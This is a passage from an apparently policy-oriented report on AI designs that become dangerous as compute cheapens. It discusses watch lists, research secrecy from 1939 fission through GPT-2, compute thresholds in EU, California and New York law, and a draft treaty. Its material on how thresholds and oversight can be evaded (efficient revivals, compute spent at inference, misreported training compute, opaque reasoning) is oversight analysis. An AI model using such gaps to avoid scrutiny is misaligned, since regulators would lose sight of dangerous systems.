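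Cotra's forecast is one of the few that someone has scored in detail. Astral Codex Ten could find the mistake because she had published each assumption separately and admitted that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. A watch list should record its assumptions in the same way. One forecast is far too few to tell whether experts are good at this kind of forecasting.

### Upkeep and the danger of a good list

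One full-time person could review a watch list of 1,000 designs every two years, spending half a day reading about each. Testing the designs would cost much more. A series of small training runs up to 10^21 FLOP would have cost about $50,000 per design at GPT-3's 2020 price, or $50 million for the whole list. The price has fallen since, but the reviewers would still have to choose which designs to test.

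Lists also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries, plus 22 models that may have belonged on it. Its compute estimates inferred from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Raising the threshold helps only briefly, since Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Dormant designs are harder to track than finished models because companies don't announce when they start pursuing one.

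The most serious objection is that a good list would help people build these designs. An entry that names the smallest useful version of a design, the one part it lacks and the date when a company could afford it is close to a project plan. Even without those details, an official list of dangerous designs could attract interest, as Gidney feared that Google's secret circuits would. A list of approved techniques, like the one in a draft treaty, mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't have to describe the dangerous ones.

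One reply is that most of the designs are already public, and the companies best able to build them employ people who know the literature. That is convincing for a famous idea such as simulated evolution, but much less so for an obscure paper that whoever compiles the list has found, explained and connected to a recent advance.

Restricted access would reduce the danger. The public version could give only a design's general type, the kind of harm it could cause and the date of the next review, while government staff and independent evaluators could see the requirements, missing inputs and test results. But a thief or dishonest insider could take the whole collection at once, and a laboratory that helped maintain it would be among the organisations best able to use it.

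Secrecy would also make the list worse. Because the post was public, strangers on the internet were able to find the unrealistic token count in Amp(GPT-7) and raise the problem of the worms. Revivals often begin in other fields, so a restricted list would need readers from many fields, and each additional reader would make a leak more likely.

A reasonable compromise is to decide entry by entry, and to publish those that only repeat what is widely known. The decision is harder when someone preparing an entry works out something new, such as a low-compute substitute for a missing part. That person has then done original research on a dangerous design, and has to decide whether to write it down at all.

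## Withholding research early, from nuclear fission to AI laboratories

A person who discovers something dangerous can withhold it, but someone else may be about to publish the same thing. Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when they realised that uranium might release enormous amounts of energy. A few tried to organise secrecy while many of their colleagues still thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if possible at all.

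### The attempt that failed in 1939

Late in 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus. If each split, or fission, releases more than one neutron, those neutrons can split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Szilard expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

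Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission, and he urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further results secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. By his own account in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. He said he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything.

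Weeks passed without a cable, and on 16 March Joliot's group reported in Nature that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their own papers that day. They then asked the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, to delay printing, and Szilard and his friends began recruiting others. By early April they had the support of leading British physicists and a promise from a group in Washington. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the US, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

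Joliot refused. His group believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep such an agreement, and wanted to publish first to help raise money for nuclear power. A mistaken news report had also convinced them that the Americans had already announced the discovery.

On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now believed a chain reaction was possible. In Britain George Thomson warned his government, and in Germany two groups of scientists separately wrote to theirs. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous. Publication probably sped up the British and German programmes, but secrecy might not have delayed them for long. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens point out in *Nuclear Fission* that the prospect of a fission bomb was already common knowledge in 1939.

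### What secrecy achieved in 1940

In February 1940, Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. Carbon would work only if it absorbed very few neutrons, and Fermi and Anderson found that it did. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but gave in when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request.

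German physicists made their own measurement in January 1941, concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that Fermi's figure could have led them to a different approach, and might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, make a good case against this. They used modern data to correct the wartime measurements of how likely a nucleus is to capture a passing neutron. The corrected figures are 3.2 millibarns for pure carbon, 4.1 for the best American graphite of 1942, and 7.7 for the purest graphite that Germany made in quantity. The German figure was high largely because the graphite contained boron. A German theorist had put the limit for a working reactor at 7.8, so a German graphite reactor would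 have had to be impractically large. The Americans succeeded because they made their graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke they had found in Pennsylvania.

Fermi's figure would not have completely surprised the Germans either, because Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same value, 3.0. Another German physicist found the boron in the graphite within months of the 1941 measurement. The army still rejected graphite in 1942 because it saw no practical way to get a purer supply. Keeping the carbon figure secret therefore probably made little difference.

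In May 1940 a more dangerous paper by Louis Turner of Princeton described how a reactor could turn the common form of uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner did not realise that this was the easiest route to a bomb, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the Physical Review published an experiment in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had not seen the connection with fission, demonstrated the first step of the process. The next month, the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed in a secret report that a reactor could make a new fissionable element.

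By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was organising a system in which journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, a small group of physicists reviewed them, and he told the editors what the group had decided. He expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates, so that their authors would get credit. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication", although it was voluntary. German troops were overrunning France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Voluntary secrecy can evidently work in a small field whose members fear the same enemy.

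However, other people could see that American physicists had stopped publishing. TIME reported that scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the Physical Review now came out once a month instead of twice. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer contained new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that there was a secret project and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942, according to The New York Review of Books. Stalin may never have seen the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, and Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on the bomb. Still, Flerov had learned from the absence of papers alone that the Americans were taking the bomb seriously, which was the most important fact.

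### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI published a paper describing the model but withheld the full version's parameters, saying people might use them to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It then released progressively larger versions over nine months.

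| Date in 2019 | Release |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI's version with 124 million parameters |
| May | OpenAI's version with 355 million |
| 20 August | OpenAI's version with 774 million |
| 22 August | A replica of the full version, by two students at Brown University |
| 5 November | OpenAI's full version, with 1.5 billion |

The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. They argued that other people could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to detect generated text. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had announced a replica in June but decided against releasing it after discussions with OpenAI and others. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers, concludes that a staged release depends on this kind of coordination, which OpenAI couldn't get from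 everyone.

Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, and said that readers found text from the full version only slightly more credible than text from the version half its size. This supports the critics, though not conclusively, because the delay gave other people time to work on detection, and OpenAI could hardly have seen misuse by anyone who hid it carefully.

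OpenAI could release GPT-2 in stages because it had already trained several sizes of the model. It published a description of the model on the first day and held back the parameters of the larger versions. Nobody has trained a full-sized version of a dormant design, so its inventor has no such parameters to hold back and can withhold only the description.

### Why AI is unlike a software flaw

People who defended full publication often borrowed their arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps defenders in the end. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2019) argue that this may not hold for AI. In their framework, publication does more harm if attackers can use the knowledge and would not have found it themselves. It does more good if it leads defenders to a remedy that works and can be widely adopted.

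Software flaws often do well on this test because attackers may already know about the flaw, and one company can usually write a patch and send it to every user. A convincing text generator exploits readers' trust, which a software patch cannot fix. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other organisations, adds that it is often unclear whom to warn. A researcher who finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft, but no equivalent organisation is responsible for people's ability to recognise fake videos.

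A new AI method could still favour defenders, for instance if it helped them find flaws in their own software first. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude only that researchers have to work out the balance for each kind of research. In an appendix they recommend judging whole lines of research rather than single papers. McMillan and Abelson's experiment illustrates why, since it looked harmless until someone read it alongside the work on fission.

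The Partnership on AI made six recommendations in 2021:

- Researchers should disclose more about their work, and should make it normal to discuss its consequences.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in a project, and should praise staff who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should include consequences in peer review, and should set up a separate review for risky papers.

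It also describes several alternatives to immediate release. Researchers can wait until defences are ready, release the work in stages, or wait for an event such as a rival coming close to the same result. They can also announce a release date, or a date on which they will reconsider.

### One review, at publication

Most of these procedures end when the paper comes out. A reviewer who asks whether anyone could misuse a design today will pass almost any dormant design, because nobody can run it yet. The 10^30 FLOP design from the start of this report would pass, although a company could afford to run it in about five years. A six-month embargo would end about four and a half years before then.

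Even a correct judgment about cost goes out of date. In 2019 a reviewer could reasonably have said that the full version of GPT-2 was too expensive for most individuals to copy. By 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train a model of that size for $672, about a seventy-fifth of the value of the computing the Brown students used.

If a second review finds that a withheld paper is harmless, reviewers can still publish it. They can't retrieve the copies of a dangerous paper that is already published, so they can only encourage defences or watch for people who try to build the design. A company that offers a model through its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020, has more control than one that publishes its method, because it can cut off access.

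The Partnership on AI suggests setting a date for reconsidering, which would suit dormant designs well if reviewers also applied it to papers they had approved. They could record roughly how much compute a design needs and what else it lacks, and return to it when either changes. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) proposed a related record, of papers that reviewers had rejected as too risky. Adding compute requirements would make it a watch list of the most worrying designs, and it would need the same protection from thieves. It would also be incomplete, since authors can post rejected papers online themselves.

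### Rediscovery and the case for publishing

Withholding a dormant design deprives the public of little at first, because nobody can use it yet. But the design has to stay secret until it becomes feasible and for some time afterwards, and other people may find the same idea. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* reports that former Manhattan Project scientists argued after the war that there was "no secret to be kept". They reasoned that Soviet physicists could study the same physical world, so secrecy would slow them only slightly and would do harm at home.

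The speed of rediscovery has varied a great deal:

| Secret | Announced or found | Matched by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's quantum attack circuits | Late March 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 2 months |
| OpenAI's training method for its reasoning model o1 | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months |
| Full version of GPT-2 | February 2019 | August 2019 | 6 months |
| US hydrogen bomb design | 1951 | 1954 | 3 years |
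| RSA encryption, found secretly at the British agency GCHQ | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |

In January 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot both described ways to train reasoning models, though outsiders can't tell how closely these methods resemble OpenAI's. The hydrogen bomb row also needs a qualification because, according to Holloway in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), Soviet spies passed on one of the ideas behind the successful design years earlier, but Soviet scientists did not see its significance at first.

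These cases overstate how easily secrets get out, because secrets that nobody has rediscovered may be missing from the record. The three fastest rediscoveries also followed a public announcement that it could be done. An inventor who wants to keep a dormant design secret would therefore do better to say nothing at all, but then nobody else could prepare for it.

If there were a 20% chance each year that someone else would publish the idea, it would have a 33% chance of staying secret for five years, but only a 2% chance of staying secret for the 17 years that a company with a fixed budget would have to wait. The yearly chance of publication is probably lower than 20% at first, because few people look for designs they can't afford to run, and higher as the design gets closer to being feasible. Secrecy might therefore last through most of the wait and fail near the end, when it mattered most.

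Shor's algorithm is the best argument for publishing. Because the paper was public, cryptographers had more than 20 years to study the threat before NIST began choosing replacements. If Shor had kept quiet and a government had found the method in secret, everyone else might have gone on using codes that the government could one day break. The argument is weaker for a design that would make AI systems harder to oversee, because developers have no equivalent of post-quantum codes to adopt. Publishing such a design would mostly help regulators and evaluators learn what to look for, and they could learn that from a confidential report.

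### What laboratories withhold now

Most secrecy about AI methods today comes from companies that want to stay ahead. OpenAI left the model's size, architecture, training compute and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval to publish harder to get. One researcher there said they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer now.

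Anthropic has said since 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that, for safety reasons, Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. DeepSeek, by contrast, has published its reasoning model's parameters and an account of how it trained the model.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company withholds research mainly for safety or for competitive advantage, because both motives lead it to withhold the same things. The Partnership on AI warned that a company might protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". One partial test is whether the company shares the research with people who oversee it but don't compete with it. A company that is mainly concerned about safety has good reason to let trusted evaluators see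 the research.

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR used internal data that the company provided to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

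This is a plausible reason, and the redaction did not hide the evidence from METR, which could even say that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Everyone else, including other researchers who might have found mistakes in METR's reasoning, has to trust its judgment. Anthropic also gave METR access voluntarily, and a company with something to hide might refuse it.

Secrecy can hide a revived design from overseers. Research on recurrent depth had been public since 2018, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra used it. With a good watch list, they would have known what to ask OpenAI, but the company had no obligation to answer.

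Designs that a laboratory invents but doesn't publish are even harder to track. Its researchers may have run small trials, seen the results improve with scale, and shelved the idea until they have more chips. No list made by outsiders would include it. Laboratories also rarely publish their failures, so an outsider may spend months worrying about a design that several companies have already tried and abandoned.

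Laboratories could reduce this problem by giving an independent body, modeled on Breit's committee, dated descriptions of the methods they have shelved, with a rough compute requirement for each. The body would keep the descriptions confidential, review them as computing became cheaper, and establish who had an idea first if a rival later published it. The laboratories would have to trust the body with some of their most valuable ideas, and physicists accepted a much simpler arrangement only when they thought they were about to be at war.

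## Legal thresholds based on training compute

OpenAI had no duty to tell the public whether GPT-6 Astra used loops, but training a model that large brings other legal duties. The European Union, California and New York have each set a training compute threshold above which developers have duties such as assessing risks, reporting incidents or publishing safety plans. These thresholds are the closest thing in current law to a warning that someone has revived a shelved design. A developer who revives one will probably cross a threshold if the design needs an enormous training run, but probably won't if somebody finds a way to train it with little compute.

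### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest rules for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities". *Recital 111*, in the act's preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data all count toward this total.

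Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the condition, or once it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company that has planned a training run of 10^27 FLOP might have to give notice before it finishes training, and perhaps before it starts. The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

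The rules took effect in August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it still updates. The threshold was already outdated by then. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's earlier *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). GPT-6 Astra was trained with nearly 100 times the threshold amount of compute.

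### Who has to review the number

The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, but Article 51 sets no date for this. Article 112 requires the Commission to reconsider the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and to report on supervision and on its AI Office by August 2028. None of these reviews specifically covers the 10^25 figure, although a general evaluation of the act, due by August 2029, could.

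The Commission's power to change the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Under the 2026 amendments published on EUR-Lex, the Commission must report on this power at least nine months before the five years end, or by about the start of November 2028. That reporting date is the nearest thing to a deadline for revisiting the threshold, though an indirect one. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to any new threshold, and either can extend that to six.

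American laws use a higher figure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first working example of a compute threshold. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, which would need less than 12 days to perform 10^26. Covering clusters was useful for tracking dormant designs because officials could learn who had the hardware before anyone chose a design to run on it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

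California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and later amended, both set their training compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Both laws place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small group that managed to pay for a huge training run would have lighter duties.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Who reviews it | When |
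|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission | "When necessary" |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Department of Technology, which advises the legislature | By 1 January 2027, then every year |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature; a new office in the Department of Financial Services reports on developers | Office reports every year; no fixed date for the number |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Secretary of Commerce | Regularly, as needed |

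California has the clearest schedule, though its Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition.

The US currently has no national threshold for officials to review. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of designs that a laboratory has invented and shelved without publishing.

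### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

If better methods divide a compute requirement by *a* each year, as in the feasibility-date formula, the number of years it takes to fall tenfold is

t = ln(10) / ln(a)

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute required by a factor of 3 each year, someone could reach that capability with 10^25 FLOP after about 2.1 years. If the factor is 60, it would take about seven months. Published estimates of algorithmic progress cover this range.

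The low and high estimates measure different things. The long-run trend is about 3× a year or slightly less. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or 2.5× a year, and the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is the same annual rate. The 60× figure comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who looked at how quickly later developers match a leading model's score. Their job is easier because they know the score can be reached and can often train on the leading model's answers.

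The faster rate is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the best models improve, but it may be the better guide to how soon the training compute needed for a known capability falls below a legal threshold. Neither rate applies to a shelved design until someone revives it and other developers start copying it.

Progress may also have sped up. In November 2026, METR analysed OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The speedup is hard to convert into a yearly rate of algorithmic progress because loss responds weakly to compute. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small Transformers, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. If that curve still applied, a sevenfold acceleration would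 imply a very large gain in efficiency. The data also come from one company and measure how well its models predict its own code, so some of the improvement could be specific to code.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. If that is right and his figure is comparable to the legal total, some of the world's most capable models were below the threshold in California and New York, and the threshold is no longer a reliable way to identify frontier models. California's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run, and McCandlish may not have counted the later training. Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained any larger model.

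Regulators have to decide what a threshold is for before they update it. In 2023, the EU's threshold was about half of GPT-4's training compute. It would have to rise to around 5 × 10^26 FLOP to be about half of GPT-6 Astra's. If the goal is instead to keep covering models as capable as those it covered in 2023, the threshold would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year for three years.

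The AI Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, which favors raising the compute threshold over time, and lobbying also favors a higher threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a proposal by Erben and others to raise it to 10^26 operations and review it periodically. This makes sense if the aim is to supervise the leading companies, but it would make the law worse at catching an old design that becomes dangerous at a modest size.

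A falling threshold would soon become impractical, though. A threshold that started at 10^26 and fell threefold every year would be below 2 × 10^21 after ten years, close to the amount of compute the individual in the earlier examples can already afford. If it fell 60-fold every year, it would reach that level in under three years.

### Who benefits from cheaper training

Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that the same spending buys better performance over time. Because both happen at once, the companies that spend most can stay ahead even as everyone else reaches the performance those companies had earlier.

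Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and a leading company can use 10^27 FLOP, a smaller firm 10^24 and an individual 10^21. If their compute stays the same and only the methods improve, the wait for each is as follows.

| Actor | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 60× a year | Training run exceeds 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | None | None | Yes |
| Smaller firm | 4.2 years | 1.1 years | No |
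| Individual | 10.5 years | 2.8 years | No |

By the time the smaller firm has the capability, the performance effect will let the company do with 10^27 FLOP what would take 10^29 with today's methods. The problem for the law is the access effect, which lets the smaller firm reach the capability with a training run below the thresholds, while only the company's run crosses one. Officials would hear about the capability from the first developer and might never hear about the others who have it.

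In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others catch up a "critical period". They want leading companies to warn governments during this period, and governments to use it to build defences. They suggest that where attack is inherently easier than defence, governments may have to control access to compute to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities.

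This advice is sensible when everyone uses similar methods, and the model assumes that every actor gets the same improvements. A revived design can violate that assumption. If the smaller firm alone finds an old method that is 100 times more efficient for this capability, it can match the company immediately with 10^24 FLOP. There might then be no critical period or notification that would start one.

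### Which revived designs would cross the threshold?

Past cases only partly support the intuition that thresholds will catch an old design revived by larger training runs but miss one revived by efficiency gains.

| Design | Training compute (FLOP) | More than 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | At most about 1.5 × 10^18 | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | None of its own | No |
| Looped model as large as GPT-6 Astra | About 10^27 | Yes |
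| Pilot version of Neuromorph | 10^29 | Yes, if the law applies to it |

AlexNet is the classic example of a method revived by larger training runs. Even at top speed, its two graphics cards could have performed about 1.5 × 10^18 operations in five and a half days, less than a millionth of the EU threshold. A training run that revives an older method therefore triggers the law only if it is comparable in size to those of today's biggest models.

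The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, ran on models that other companies had trained. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is above the EU's training compute threshold, so its developer has legal duties. But the program's changes to its own code would add nothing to the model's training compute.

The looped model would cross the threshold, but an ordinary Transformer of the same size would too, so officials would learn only that somebody had trained a large model. The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation of a model's architecture, and the AI Office could find out about the loops if it knew to request that documentation.

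The EU threshold might not cover Neuromorph, because it applies only to general-purpose models and it is debatable whether a simulated brain is one. Officials would also have to decide whether the compute used on thousands of rejected brains counts toward the total for the one that survived.

The second half of the expectation, that thresholds miss efficient revivals, holds up better, except for large companies, which tend to use efficiency gains to get more capability. If a company finds a method that is ten times as efficient, it may well train a model just as large, which would be more capable and still cross the threshold. This is especially likely with a scale-dependent improvement, which helps most in large runs. Revivals are most likely to go unnoticed when they come from people who couldn't have afforded a large run.

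### Small models and long answers

Small models are becoming more capable. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 openly available language models. The model size needed to score 35% on a combination of six tests fell about tenfold in a year. The size needed for scores as high as 50% showed a similar downward trend, and the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%.

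Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size, so developers can use more compute on a small model by training it on more text. But by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a 30-billion-parameter model would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about a quarter of that compute. Some of the apparent progress may also come from developers tuning their models to the tests, as Puri acknowledges.

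Puri, who works at the research organisation RAND, then estimated the compute needed to run harmful campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. The campaigns were based on real cases and included disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Ten V100s, an older data-centre GPU, would have been enough for any one of them, and ten cost a few thousand dollars on eBay. However, Puri says it is unproven that models of this size are good enough to make every campaign succeed.

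Limits low enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also have stopped ordinary work. Puri made the same estimate for ordinary jobs such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training recommendation systems, and each took more compute than any of the campaigns.

Developers can also spend compute after training. A model may do better if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it does extra work on each answer. None of the thresholds in the EU act, Biden's order or the UK's voluntary approach covers compute spent running a model.

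A dormant design that searches through millions of candidate answers could therefore become affordable to run without any training run crossing a legal threshold. Biden's order might have covered it through the rule on large computing clusters.

### The dispute over thresholds

Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", is one of the strongest critics of compute thresholds, which she considers shortsighted. According to *Beyond Training*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, because better methods keep changing what a given amount of compute can do, and that a model trained with more compute can be less dangerous than one trained with less. Much also depends on how people use the finished model.

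Lennart Heim, Leonie Koessler and others reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not measure their risk, and that evaluations can then determine what safety measures each one needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", to be updated as technology changes. Compute is practical for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training, when no one can yet test the model, and because a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

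The reply is convincing for harmless models that cross the threshold, because under a good filter, a huge but unremarkable model like Grok 4 would face little more than some unnecessary testing.

The defense of thresholds is much less convincing for dangerous models that stay below them. A later evaluation can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, but nothing triggers an evaluation of a dangerous model that doesn't. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest for the designs this report covers, which become dangerous through efficiency or through compute spent on answers. Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that other measures have to cover these cases. The main disagreement is whether governments will create those measures once they have a convenient number to cite.

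The thresholds also depend on developers reporting their training compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' reports, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A large company seems less likely to misreport deliberately than to disagree in good faith about what to count, but a group that wanted to revive a dangerous design quietly would have a strong reason to lie.

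### Designating a model below the threshold

The EU does have another way to reach small models. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it used less than 10^25 FLOP. It has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*:

- the number of parameters
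- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users have access
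- the number of registered end users

The fourth and fifth criteria could catch a small but dangerous model, such as one that helps design proteins and is general enough to fall under the act. None of the seven criteria directly concerns oversight. A model that reasoned entirely in unreadable numbers would meet no more of them than an otherwise similar model that wrote all its reasoning down. But the Commission can amend Annex XIII as well as the threshold, and could add a criterion such as opaque serial depth. The Commission has noted that it could also add thresholds. One of these could be a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, like the one in Biden's order.

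Somebody first has to bring a small model to the Commission's attention, and the act gives part of this job to a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. At least a simple majority of the members must agree (31 people if all 60 seats are filled), according to Springlex's copy of the panel's rules, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

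The panel is the body in current law best suited to keeping a watch list, since its members know the research and can gather information on their own initiative. But an alert has to concern a particular model and name a contact at the company that provides it. A design that exists only in a paper has no provider, so the panel can't issue an alert about it until somebody has built it. The panel could still advise the AI Office informally and prepare the reasons for an alert in advance.

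The Commission appears to be giving the compute threshold priority over the criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) summarised an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. According to the note, the Commission had moved work on the criteria down the list.

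## Proposals to restrict kinds of AI design and research

Some researchers want governments to ban large training runs and outlaw certain kinds of AI research before anybody builds a dangerous design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed treaty of this kind, led by the United States and China. Its four authors, who all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

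### The draft agreement

Unlike the thresholds in current law, those in the draft agreement would stop a training run or put inspectors in the room.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance approval, monitoring and approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 | Ban |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model older than the agreement | Ban |

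The ban would start slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of 2025, and at about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra. People could keep using existing models. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

Governments would enforce the thresholds by moving every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone with that many at home could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24.

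The technical body would also keep a list of approved techniques, the AI Technique Whitelist. Before a monitored run, the developer would have to hand over its code and give inspectors access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on the list, and either country could refuse permission.

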